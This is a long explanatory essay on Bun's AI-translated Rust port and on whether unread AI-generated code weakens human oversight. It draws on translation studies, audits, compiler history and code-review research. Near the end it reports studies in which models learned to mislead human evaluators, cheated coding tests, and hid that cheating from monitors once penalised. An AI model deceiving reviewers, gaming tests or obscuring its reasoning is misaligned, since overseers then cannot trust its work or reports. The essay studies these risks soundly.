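To show the advantage of a literal translation, Sumner uses a function that decides what happens when a JavaScript program declares the same name twice. The Rust version has the same conditions in the same order as the Zig version, and the same comment. Someone who suspects an error can compare the two versions side by side and look for the line that differs, although the assertion shows that this doesn't always work.

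A literal translation keeps much of what the owner wanted to get rid of. In July 2026, Bun's Rust code contained about 13,000 uses of the word "unsafe", covering about 27,000 of 780,000 lines. Sumner puts the share at about 4%, close to the figure for Android's Rust. Of the unsafe blocks, 78% are a single line, either a pointer that came from C++ or a call to a C library. Some of this will never go away, because Bun runs JavaScript on an engine written in C++, and about a fifth of Bun's own code is also C++. Rust's guarantee doesn't cover any of that C++ code.

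This is still an improvement on Zig, which has no such label to search for, but checking every use of the word at one minute each would take a reviewer more than five working weeks. A minute would often be too short, because an unsafe line can depend on code some distance away. Before the merge, one of the reviewing agents caught an example on Windows. Bun called a C library to close a connection, which the library does a little later, but Rust automatically freed the connection's memory at the end of the block, so the library would have gone on using freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled, and the fault came from Rust's automatic cleanup, which is supposed to prevent such errors.

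Wallach's programme at DARPA, TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), measures both behaviour and code quality, because a translation can do well on one and badly on the other. A team could avoid most failures by copying the C into unsafe Rust, or score well on quality with a tidy program that does the wrong thing. The programme began in June 2025 with six teams, whose methods range from machine learning to programming language theory. DARPA tested them on small C programs written for the purpose, some with deliberately awkward features, and measured translation failures and how idiomatic the code was. In February 2026, Wallach considered it too early to say who was winning.

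Tadesse and colleagues measured the trade-off between the two. They took 300 C programs from programming contests, averaging just over 60 lines, and had the model GPT-5.2 translate each one from the C code, from an English description of what the program does, and from both. The model had written the descriptions in a separate request, which told it to leave out how the program works. To check each description, the researchers had the model write a new C program from it and ran the tests on that program. If the program failed, the model revised the description, up to three times.

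Translating from the code gave the most reliable results, but the Rust code stayed close to the original C. These translations kept the variable names in 98% of cases and the loop structure in 91%, and more than a fifth reproduced variables that did nothing. Translations from the description had about a sixth as many unsafe blocks and fewer than half as many warnings from Clippy, Rust's standard style checker. They also replaced the original algorithm in 91% of cases, for example by calling Rust's built-in square root where the C program calculated its own.

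That freedom explains some of the failures. One contest program finds cube roots by starting from a guess and improving it until it is close enough. The first description left out the starting guess, which looks like an internal detail. The model chose a different one, and the program printed a different number because the result depends on the starting guess. With the check on descriptions, 95.3% of these translations passed, compared with 86% without it. The 95.3% figure may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same tests to check the descriptions and to judge the Rust.

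Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Req2Rust*, translated seven larger C++ projects of roughly 5,000 to 15,000 lines into Rust. They compared Claude Code, used without special guidance, with their own method, which first lists the behaviours the translation must preserve and then has agents check the Rust against the list. Both used the same model, and all the translations compiled.

| Study | How the agents or model worked | Passed | Unsafe code |
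|---|---|---|---|
| Tadesse and colleagues | from the C code | 98.6% of programs | 82 blocks |
| Tadesse and colleagues | from a checked description | 95.3% of programs | 14 blocks |
| Tadesse and colleagues | from both | 98.3% of programs | 22 blocks |
| Wang and colleagues | without special guidance | 69.5% of tests | 0.31% of the code |
| Wang and colleagues | from a list of required behaviours | 91.9% of tests | 1.78% of the code |
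| Wang and colleagues | the same, without the step that removes unsafe code | 91.9% of tests | 5.00% of the code |

The agent without guidance wrote the least unsafe code but failed the most tests. Wang and colleagues found a reason when they tried both methods on parts of OpenHarmony, a large open-source operating system. The C++ code for managing windows calls the system's graphics service, and a Rust program can make such calls only through unsafe code. The unguided agent mostly left the calls out and stored the values in Rust variables instead. Its translation of that part contained no unsafe code but lost much of its connection to the graphics service. A low unsafe count can therefore mean either that a translation is safer or that it does less.

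The study's pass rates also need careful interpretation. In one project, the unguided translation passed 3.3% of the tests, partly because it had changed how other code creates and reads messages, so the tests no longer matched the code. That change is a serious fault if other programs depend on the old interface, but a much smaller one if none do.

The trade-off between literal and idiomatic code is smaller than these differences suggest. When Wang and colleagues removed the step that reduces unsafe code, the share of unsafe code nearly tripled but the pass rate stayed the same, so the extra unsafe code was not preserving any behaviour that the tests could detect. For the short contest programs, giving the model both the code and the description kept nearly all the reliability and removed most of the unsafe blocks, but cost about four times as much.

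*Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (Dehghan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, Rustine, that gets some of the same benefit by cleaning up the C first. Rustine replaces arithmetic on addresses with numbered positions in a list, then runs the original tests and undoes the change if they fail. A language model translates the program only after these checks, so faults from the clean-up aren't mistaken for faults from the translation. On 23 programs of up to 13,200 lines, all the translations compiled, and together they passed 87% of 1.2 million assertions. The researchers call this 87% functional equivalence, which is generous because the tests ran only 72% of the lines. The Rust was safer and more idiomatic overall than that of six earlier tools.

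Sumner planned to clean up the code after translating it, which is sensible for a team that already knows the Zig version. But each improvement makes the Rust less like the Zig, so the comparison that justified a literal translation gradually becomes impossible. By then, somebody needs to understand the Rust without referring to the Zig.

### What memory safety leaves untouched

Even a translation with no unsafe code could halt when it shouldn't, as Bun did with the damaged text file. Wallach mentions a November 2025 outage at the internet company Cloudflare, caused by a Rust program that tried to use a value that wasn't there. A translation could also do the wrong thing without halting, and the best evidence of how much that matters comes from the Rust version of the basic Unix commands.

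Experienced developers wrote these commands in Rust to replace the GNU versions, so this is not a case of AI translation. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, made them the default in its 25.10 release. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports that an internal assessment raised serious concerns, and that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, hired the security firm Zellic to examine the code before the next long-term release. Zellic's report on the most sensitive commands lists 73 findings: seven critical, 11 of high impact, 29 medium and 26 low (quoted in Coopersmith, 2026, *Security audit of rust-coreutils*). A second round on the remaining commands found 40 more. Of the 113 issues, 44 received entries in the public register of security flaws.

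None of the 44 was a classic memory error, according to the project's maintainers, whom Heise's *Rust Coreutils 0.9.0* cites. corrode also found no buffer overflows, no use of freed memory and no double frees among them, and lists nine memory faults that GNU's developers fixed in the C versions between 2021 and 2026. That is good evidence that Rust does what its supporters say, though an audit can only report what it finds. The Rust commands went wrong in other ways:

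- `kill -1` should complain that the user hasn't said which process to signal. The Rust version told every process it could reach to shut down.
- `chmod`, which changes permissions, reported success for a whole folder if it succeeded on the last file, even if it had failed on others.
- `rm` correctly refused to delete the current folder when the user called it `.` but deleted its contents when the user called it `./`.
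- `comm`, which compares files, replaced any bytes that weren't valid Unicode, so it silently corrupted text in older encodings. The name José causes trouble in "Hello" for the same reason.

Comparing the two versions' output would reveal all four, provided someone thought of the right input. The largest group of faults is harder to find this way. *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) describes one in `mkfifo`, a command that creates a pipe, which is a special file through which programs pass data. When a user asks for a pipe that only its owner may use, the GNU version creates it with those permissions. The Rust version created a pipe that everyone could read and write, and restricted it a moment later. Both versions printed nothing, returned 0 and left the same pipe. But before the Rust version restricted the pipe, another user could replace it with a link to some other file, and the change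 of permissions would then apply to that file. If an administrator ran the command, it could be a file that the attacker had no right to touch.

The two versions of `mkfifo` are equivalent by the usual standard of output and error codes. A definition of equivalence can tell them apart only if it treats the actions of other programs as part of the input and counts every intermediate state those programs could see. Few test suites do that. uutils' *Rust Coreutils 0.9.0 Release* reports that version 0.8.0 of the Rust commands passed 94.74% of GNU's own tests. Funk found the `mkfifo` fault in that version, on a fully updated Ubuntu 26.04. He contributes to the GNU version and admits that he may overestimate how much such faults matter in practice. Canonical evidently thought they mattered, because it kept GNU's commands for copying, moving and deleting files in Ubuntu 26.04.

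corrode considers a fault in `chroot` the worst in the audit. This command confines a program to one folder, which the program then treats as the whole file system. The Rust version entered the folder first and then looked up the user's name, while it still had full administrator rights. Looking up a name can load code from the file system, which by then was the folder, so anyone able to write there could run their own code as administrator. The GNU version looks up the name before entering. The repair was to move one line above another, and corrode remarks that the mistake doesn't jump out on a first read. A literal translation of the GNU program would have kept the lines in the safe order, even if nobody involved knew why the order mattered.

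## The argument that unread code weakens oversight, and the comparison with compilers

A program can therefore be correct even if nobody responsible for it can explain how it works. Critics of Bun's port see this as a loss of control. The port's defenders reply that programmers stopped reading their compilers' machine code decades ago and still control their software.

### Unread code and unreadable code

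Code is unread if no person has read it, and unreadable if no person could understand it in the time available. Code is often both, but it can be one without the other.

A million-line port could consist entirely of short, clearly named functions that closely follow the old program. Even if nobody had read any of it, a programmer could find out in a few minutes how it closes a network connection.

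The video game *Quake III Arena* contains the opposite case, a short routine that estimates one divided by the square root of a number. It takes the 32 bits that represent the number, treats them as a whole number, halves that and subtracts the result from 1,597,463,007. A line of ordinary arithmetic then improves the estimate. Many programmers have read this routine since the game's source became public, but few could say why it works without looking up an explanation, and the comment beside the subtraction doesn't give one.

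More time spent reading would help people understand the port but might not help them understand the routine. They can still know exactly what the routine does, because a computer can run it on all 4.3 billion possible inputs and measure the error for each one. Nobody can test a million-line program that way, so the port may well behave in more unexpected ways, even though its code is clearer.

Size also blurs the distinction. Nobody could have read all of Bun's million new lines before the merge, so the port was unreadable for that purpose, even if its functions were clear. For other purposes, a reader can skip most of it. Gaynor argues in *Optimize for Auditability* that a reviewer looking for memory errors in Rust needs to check only the unsafe blocks and the code in the same module that they depend on. But that reviewer would learn little about what the rest of the program does.

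### Oversight and verification

Human oversight is people's ability to find out what a system does and to stop or correct it. Verification is a narrower task, in which people or machines check whether a program meets a stated requirement. *DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013), a guide to aviation's rules for software tools, also distinguishes verification from validation. In validation, users check that the requirements themselves cover what they need, because a tool can meet all its written requirements and still be unsuitable.

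A build server can run Bun's tests overnight, but people learn only that the tests passed. Oversight matters when a question comes up that nobody foresaw. For example, Bun's tests never reached the port's mistaken limit on long file names. When real projects did, somebody had to find the cause and work out the correct limit.

Stopping a program usually takes less knowledge than correcting it. In the first weeks after the merge, Bun's team could have switched from the Rust version back to the Zig version without understanding the code of either. To diagnose and fix a fault, people need to know the code or have a tool that can substitute for that knowledge.

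### The argument and its advocates

The case against unread code rests on four premises:

1. Oversight requires that someone can find out what software does and correct it.
2. People have done this largely by reading code, or by relying on others who read it.
3. AI translation produces code that is unread and sometimes unreadable.
4. No other check supplies the same knowledge.

Therefore, AI translation weakens oversight.

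Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. Premise 3 holds for Bun but not for every AI translation, since a developer who directs agents in small steps can read the code along the way. Most of the dispute is about whether people used to learn about software by reading it, and whether anything else can give them the same knowledge.

Two days after the merge, Liu (2026) argued in *My Thoughts on Bun's Rust Rewrite* that code people don't understand should not run in production, because when a fault appears they won't know where to start looking. Two bots had approved the port, but the only human on the list of reviewers had not yet responded. Liu expected few problems in the short term. Liu thought the greater danger was that agents might translate each function faithfully and still break design constraints that span many functions and "live only in the original author's head".

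Sumner wrote the original Bun and read part of the port, so he presumably knew many of those constraints. But the narrower claim that nobody has read the whole port is still true.

*Bun's Migration from Zig to Rust as a Potential Case Study*, a forum essay, presents the port as a small model of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose power to AI systems bit by bit and without a confrontation. Bun's developers once wrote the Zig themselves and knew it line by line. Later they left the writing to agents but still knew the language and its hidden assumptions. Now they supervise through tests, audits and more AI. The essay proposes runaway growth of the code as the easiest early sign of failure. No such growth had appeared by July. Bun then had about 780,000 lines of Rust, fewer than Sumner merged in May, although the two counts may treat comments differently.

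In *AI and Secure Code Generation*, the security specialists Aitel and Geer (2025) expect that people will lose their knowledge of the code and also "lose track of why the code even exists" once AI systems decide for themselves which faults matter. Aitel had joined OpenAI the year before, so the worry isn't confined to opponents of AI companies. They accept that people are losing knowledge of the code, and they recommend continuous monitoring by AI and records of the models, prompts and data behind each program, rather than more reading. They hope these checks can make up for some of the loss.

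### Doubts about reading

Some objectors doubt that people ever had the knowledge they are supposedly losing. The blog Educated Guesswork ridicules the idea that users could review the source of any substantial program, and concludes that they have to trust the vendor. A comment below the forum essay compares Bun's port to programmers' old habit of copying code from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow without really reading it. In *For whom the bell tolls*, 0x4d44 describes producing about 100,000 lines in a few weeks with OpenAI's Codex. The developer had managed many people over the years but could never review all their work, and relied instead on trust and "a sense of smell".

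These descriptions of how people use software are fair, but premise 2 allows for them because it includes relying on others who read the code. Users trust a vendor partly because somebody there knows the program. A manager who hasn't read a colleague's code can ask the colleague about it. If nobody has read a port, the people who trust it are relying on a model and a set of test results. The code copied from Stack Overflow is a closer parallel, but it was usually only part of a program whose programmers knew the rest.

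Another objection is that people can learn the same things without reading the code. Although written by a supporter of open-source software, *The right thing for the wrong reasons: FLOSS doesn't imply security* (2022) argues that nobody needs the source code to evaluate a program's security or understand how it behaves when it runs. Willison asks how anyone can responsibly merge a million lines, and points to Bun's test suite, its adversarial reviewing agents and Sumner's practice of correcting the process.

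Stannard's *Software 2.0* gives the most careful defence of not reading the code, because he limits it to one project. His program ShellSyntaxTree splits typed computer commands into parts such as the command's name and inputs. Netclaw, his AI assistant, uses the result to decide which commands it may run without asking a person. Agents worked on the program unattended for about two and a half days, and Stannard rarely reads what they write. He defends this on the grounds that the program has a narrow job, that it can run through thousands of sample commands in under a minute, and that he learns of failures quickly because he also develops Netclaw. If a command is too complex to analyse, the program reports this instead of guessing.

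Bun has many tests, but its job is broad, so by these standards people should still read its code. Stannard thinks people should read most code from language models. Even in his project, some failures are easier to notice than others. Users will complain if Netclaw asks permission too often, but if it wrongly approves a command, they won't see that it should have asked. He looks for both kinds of failure, but he can't rely on users to report the second.

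*Can chatbots craft correct code?* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes an incident that suggests what someone who knows the code can add to testing. Vendetect, the security company's tool for finding copied code, crashed while a developer was using it. Claude blamed a function that calls itself repeatedly and rewrote it. The tool stopped crashing but no longer produced any output. The engineer who had written the original function found Claude's explanation plausible until the tests failed. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capital letters, which a Mac normally treats as the same name. The tests were enough to reject the repair, but the engineer also knew that the function calls itself only a few times on real data, so it hadn't needed repair.

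### Why people trust compilers

0x4d44 also makes the comparison with compilers: "We no longer review the assembly they produce." (Assembly is a readable form of machine code.) Several people at an AI conference told the engineer from Trail of Bits much the same, and added that some programmers had once resisted C because it gave them less control than assembly.

Programmers did not stop checking overnight. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* recalls that people who wrote assembly still had to look at the ones and zeros to see exactly what the computer was doing. With FORTRAN and C, they began to rely on the source code instead, though early compilers gave them reasons for doubt. Today, compilers have four properties that justify leaving their output unread, and an AI translator has only some of them:

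| What supports trust in a compiler | AI translator, while people maintain the old source | AI translator, after they abandon it |
|---|---|---|
| Defined semantics: fixed rules for what the source means | Partly: the old program has a defined meaning, but nothing forces the model to keep it | The new code has a defined meaning, but people have no up-to-date original to compare it with |
| Repeatable output | No | No |
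| Millions of users | Partly: many people use the model, but each translation is a new program | Partly, for the same reason |
| A source text that people still read | Yes, the old program | Only if people read the translation |

Vando argues in *Nondeterminism's not the problem* that the decisive difference between compilers and AI agents is semantics. A programming language defines what source code means, so a compiler's output is either faithful to the source or not, whereas a request in English has no fixed meaning. But an agent translating Bun starts from Zig code, whose meaning is defined, so the comparison with compilers works better for translation than for most other tasks people give agents. The comparison is weaker for the translator itself, because a compiler's developers write the language's rules into it, while a model learns from examples and may depart from the rules without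 warning.

Trail of Bits tested this by asking Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to translate a C function that adds 1 to an integer into Python. All three wrote the same obvious function. Where the C integer would overflow, the Python version returns the next number, which the company counts as a change of meaning that all three models missed. The example is weaker than it looks, because the Python agrees with the C wherever C defines the result. The translation could still break a program that relied on how one particular compiler handled overflow.

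### Wrong code from real compilers

Compilers also fail to follow the rules of the language. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The programs avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standard of the time and don't depend on the 52 points that the standard leaves to the compiler, so each program should give the same result with any compiler. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the output of the resulting programs. If the output from one compiler's version differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong.

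Over three years, researchers testing C compilers reported more than 325 new bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested, including several that engineers routinely use for safety-critical devices, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC, a widely used free compiler, mishandled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true. The C code was correct, so nobody could have found the error by reading it.

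This gives some support to defenders of unread code, since people have kept control of their software even though compilers make mistakes and hardly anyone reads their output. But many of these bugs appear only with unusual combinations of features. The researchers could also prove the compilers wrong, because each test program had one right answer and unrelated compilers never gave the same wrong one. Models may be less independent of each other than compilers are. The three identical Python functions are only one small example, but if models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than agreement between compilers.

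CompCert did much better than the other compilers. Its developers have a computer-checked proof that its central stages preserve the meaning of the program. Csmith found wrong-code bugs in parts without a proof, and a gap in CompCert's description of one type of processor. But after six CPU-years of testing (equivalent to one processor running for six years), it had found no wrong-code bugs in the middle stages, where all the other compilers had failed. This is stronger evidence for leaving a translator's output unread than user satisfaction, however widespread. But it depends on a proof about the translator itself, and nobody has one for a language model.

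Ordinary compilers have a long public record of repairs. *Toward understanding compiler bugs in GCC and LLVM* (Sun, Zhang and Su, 2016) covers about 50,000 bugs and 30,000 fixes in the two compilers over more than a decade. When developers fix a compiler, every program it compiles can benefit. Lessons from one AI port carry over less easily to the next, but some do. For example, if agents keep confusing Zig's `assert` with Rust's `debug_assert!`, the next engineer can warn against it in the porting guide.

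Repeatability also matters for repairs, although Vando calls determinism irrelevant. A model that always made the same mistake would indeed be no safer, but a compiler user who finds a bug can wait for a corrected version and compile the same source again. Trail of Bits points out that a model often gives different code for the same request, and that updates to the model change the results further. During the port, Sumner had an advantage similar to a compiler user's, because he could correct the guide and have files translated again. He lost it once his team began to change the Rust, since a new translation would overwrite their work.

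### When the old source goes

As long as people maintain the original program and generate the translation from it, they can read the original to learn what the program should do. They can also make corrections in the original and translate it again. An organisation could work this way with c2rust, which applies fixed rules, but its programmers would have to keep writing C. With agents, each new translation could introduce new differences.

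Bun's team chose to drop the Zig version. It remains in the project's history, but it becomes a less reliable guide as the Rust changes. The Rust is now the source code that programmers or agents have to change when something is wrong. Leaving it unread is different from ignoring compiler output, because compiler users can still read the source code that the output came from.

### Thompson's compiler

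People can read a program's source code and still not know what the program does. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984), who helped create the Unix operating system, describes how he hid a backdoor in a C compiler. He first made the compiler recognise Unix's login program and compile it wrongly, so that the login program would accept a password he knew as well as the user's own. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon have become suspicious.

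But the C compiler is itself written in C, and programmers compile each new version with the old one. Thompson therefore added a second trick, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both tricks into the result. He compiled this version once and then deleted the tricks from the source. The source of both programs was then clean, but each new compiler still contained the backdoor and passed it on.

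Cox (2023) later ran Thompson's actual program, as described in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*. According to thaliaarchi's second-hand account in *Trusting Trust*, someone at Thompson's company noticed the backdoored compiler because it grew by one byte each time it compiled itself.

Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code, and that trusting the people who wrote it may matter more. If he is right, reading source code is not enough, but he needed such an elaborate trick only because people do read it. An attacker, or a model that someone had tampered with, could put an ordinary backdoor into a port that nobody reads. Nothing suggests that this happened to Bun.

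Compiler users can also detect Thompson's trick with a second, independent compiler, as David A. Wheeler showed in a 2009 dissertation. A tester uses the second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is clean, it should produce the same bytes from that source. The test depends on repeatable output, so it can't show whether a language model's translation is faithful.

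### When generated code may go unreviewed

Aviation authorities have had to decide when engineers may leave generated code unreviewed. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, sorts programs into levels by how much harm a failure could do, starting with level A for catastrophic failures. A companion document, DO-330, covers the tools for writing and checking software. The US regulator, the FAA, accepts both as one way, but not the only way, to meet its requirements (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017).

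Engineers need to qualify a tool, which means establishing its reliability for a particular project, only if they don't fully verify its output. A code generator for level A software must meet the strictest of five qualification levels, because its mistakes could end up in the aircraft. Pothon compares the effort to that of developing the aircraft software itself.

These generators turn a design model, such as the model of a control system, into source code. Their developers must write down every translation rule, check that the rules are correct and test that the generator follows them. Engineers may then count the generator's qualification towards six objectives for checking source code, including whether it follows the design and whether every part of it traces back to a requirement. They must still calculate the longest time the code could take to run and confirm that the generator processed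 all its input. With an unqualified generator, they must verify the code by other means, and *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) adds that they are not allowed to reduce their testing.

At level A, DO-178C calls for extra verification when a compiler adds machine code that doesn't correspond directly to the source, in a passage quoted by Rapita Systems. LDRA's example is an automatic check on the bounds of a list. AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* (2016) analyses one compiler's output to support this verification. So some compiler output is examined, although tools can do much of the examination. Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska built a tool to trace machine code back to its source for an Airbus control system, described in *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015). The authorities accepted their procedure for level A.

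A fixed-rule translator like c2rust could in principle go through this kind of qualification, because its developers could list its rules. It is hard to see how a language model could. Sumner's porting guide contained many rules, but the agents could depart from them or meet cases the guide didn't cover. The remaining option is to verify the output. For that, Pothon considers two tools independent only if their developers have taken steps to stop them making the same mistake, such as using separate teams or different methods, and he rules out shared components. He offers this as his own view because aviation specialists could not agree on the subject. By that standard, one copy of Claude reviewing another's Rust would not count as an independent check.

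It would be unreasonable to demand the precautions of a flight-control system from Bun, or from most other programs. But Pothon stresses that engineers must not use the generator to verify the model, even if the generator is qualified. They have to check the model separately, and it remains a text that people can read and correct. Since Bun's team stopped maintaining the Zig code, the only such text it has had is the Rust itself.

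## What human code review finds and what AI review can replace

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change before it becomes part of the program. The best-known purpose is to find faults, but a reviewer may also notice that the author means harm. Reviewing spreads knowledge too, because the reviewer has to learn how the new code works. A reviewer who approves a change shares responsibility for it, so there is someone to ask when it fails. How much oversight a team loses by merging unread code depends on how well human reviewers did each of these jobs and which jobs an AI reviewer can take over.

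### What reviewers comment on

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird studied Microsoft teams that reviewed each other's changes through a shared tool. They watched and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the programmers' most common main reason for reviewing, given by 44% of them, but only 14% of the comments were about defects. Another 29% suggested tidier or more readable code, and five comments were about security. Most of the defects were small logic errors, such as a condition that overlooked an unusual case.

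As the blog Entropic Thoughts points out, a low share of comments about defects doesn't prove that reviewers miss them. The 570 comments came from 200 discussions, or about two comments on defects for every five discussions, and a team might be satisfied with that. To measure what reviewers miss, researchers need code with known defects.

Reviewers told Bacchelli and Bird that their main difficulty was understanding what a change was for. About 91% of the programmers said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and many added that people who knew the files left deeper comments and found subtler faults. A reviewer of a port who has never seen the original program starts with the same disadvantage.

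The managers also valued review for reasons unrelated to defects. They wanted to ensure that nobody could change the code "secretly", and they wanted "backup developers" for parts that only one or two experts knew. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) adds governance and training new team members. These benefits are hard to count because a reviewer can learn a lot without writing any comments.

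### Faults that readers miss

In a 2013 experiment on security review, researchers hired 30 developers to read the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. One type was SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form and the application runs them. None of the developers found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report problems.

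Another experiment used code that failed to check its input properly. Many developers who had overlooked the flaw found it once the researchers warned them about it, so they had the knowledge but had not been looking for it. But 60 participants could not find it even after the warning.

Reviewers find more defects when they read slowly. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs whose developers had reviewed their own work. Developers who read 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code. They already knew what the code was supposed to do. Another reviewer would have to work that out first, but might notice mistakes the author had stopped seeing.

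Publishing the code lets more people read it, but two famous cases show how little this can achieve. OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. At the end of 2011, its developers added a feature for checking that a connection is still alive. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the same message back. The code did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent about 65,000, and receive tens of thousands of bytes from the server's memory, possibly including passwords or encryption keys. A second developer reviewed the change and missed the error. The flaw, known as Heartbleed, was in public releases for two years before researchers at Google and the security firm Codenomicon found it independently in 2014.

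Heartbleed is also an argument for translating such programs. The code failed to compare two lengths, and the bounds checks in safe Rust would normally have stopped the copying that followed. For this kind of fault, an automatic check is better than a human reader, who can get tired.

The second case was a deliberate attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes for more than two years and gained the authority to publish releases. In early 2024, two releases contained a backdoor that, on some Linux systems, let the holder of a secret key run commands through the remote login service. Jia Tan had hidden the harmful machine code in files that looked like test samples. The script that activated it was in the packaged releases but missing from the public repository, where people would normally read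 the code.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor because logins on his test machine took about half a second too long. Few people had installed the affected releases by then, since most Linux distributions had them only in test versions. Reviewers had missed the attack, and reading the repository alone would not have revealed all of it. But Freund could trace the delay to its cause because he could take the package apart and read its scripts.

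### The hours needed to read Bun

A second limit on reading speed comes from a Cisco study, which the makers of the review tool described in a CM Crossroads article. Fifty developers carried out 2,500 reviews over ten months and reported fewer defects per line when they read faster or reviewed more code at once. The article recommends reading no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour, for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes at a time. It concludes that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. The study counted only the defects that reviewers reported, and its sponsor sells review software, but Kemerer and Paulk also found that speed matters.

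In July 2026, Bun had about 780,000 lines of Rust. The reading time is therefore:

- 780,000 ÷ 400 = 1,950 hours at the faster rate;
- 780,000 ÷ 200 = 3,900 hours at the slower rate.

Ten people each reading for two hours a day would need between 98 and 195 working days. Comparing every function with the Zig original would take longer.

That is a lot of time, but a large company could spare it. Sumner estimated that a rewrite by hand would have taken three engineers a year, or roughly 6,000 hours, so reading the port would have taken between a third and two thirds as many hours. The main objection is that reading it would have used up much of the time the agents saved, and the readers might still have missed nearly half of the defects.

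One person could read just the unsafe blocks in a few weeks, but reviewing a whole port is still a large job even when it is divided into pull requests. GitHub's 128 pull requests for the Copilot runtime averaged more than 6,000 lines each, so a careful reviewer would have needed 16 to 31 hours for each one.

### How people review agents' work

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether people read code more carefully when they think AI wrote it. They tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners reviewing four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of an invented AI tool. Participants looked at a passage for longer when it had the label, by up to 60% for more complex code. Their eyes moved over it in the same way, though, which the researchers take to mean that they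 read it no more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but the study did not measure whether participants found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

Outside the laboratory, many changes by AI agents get no recorded review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from agents to popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and AI tools were the only reviewers for 59% of the rest. A person took part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests, although others may have read a change without leaving a record.

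The comparison with human authors is less alarming. In projects that received changes from both, people took part about equally often, but they did different things:

| | Changes by agents | Changes by people |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something reviewed the change | 71% | 65% |
| A person took part in the review | 30% | 31% |
| Only people reviewed the change | 6% | 17% |
| Share of people's comments that gave orders to an AI | 26% | 2% |

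Low rates of human review are thus partly a feature of these projects, whoever writes the code. But with agents, people spend more of their effort telling the machine what to do next and less judging the code themselves.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, during which its management told engineers to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, and each reviewer had twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with AI review rose from 19% to 84%.

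The company's code did not obviously get worse. Reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) made up a slightly smaller share of all changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The lost reviews may not have been finding much, or the AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer did. Reverts may also be too crude a measure, since they don't count security holes, service failures or code that has become harder to change. He and colleagues therefore rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

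*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code, while He and colleagues found no difference. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source repositories for AI research and development and found that human reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines as signs of automation increased. The rate of review fell for changes with and without detectable AI use, so people may be paying less attention to human-written code as well.

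### Training that makes faults harder to see

Code that looks right can also mislead a reader. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied a common training method that rewards a model for answers people approve of. They gave people a few minutes to judge answers the model wrote before and after this training. The training did not make the model's programs correct more often, but it made people about 18 percentage points more likely to accept incorrect ones. The trained model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually check for. Some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

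Training can also have the opposite effect. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much weaker model could check. They alternately trained it to give correct solutions and to give wrong ones that would fool the checker, and retrained the checker on both as they went. People with little time then judged the honest solutions more accurately than before, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. The method also relied on problems with known answers, and a port does not have a known answer for every function.

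Both experiments used models that are now old, and developers have since relied more on automatic tests to reward models for writing code, but the problem persists in a different form. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model in training had learned to pass coding tests by cheating, and that a second model could often detect this by reading the first one's written reasoning. When they penalised the first model for reasoning that revealed cheating, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A reviewer, human or AI, is therefore more trustworthy if its verdicts are not also used to train the model that wrote the code.

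Sumner saw agents write long comments justifying workarounds, and a reader in a hurry might have accepted the explanation instead of checking the code. Nothing indicates, though, that anyone trained Claude to deceive Bun's reviewers.

### Review by a second AI

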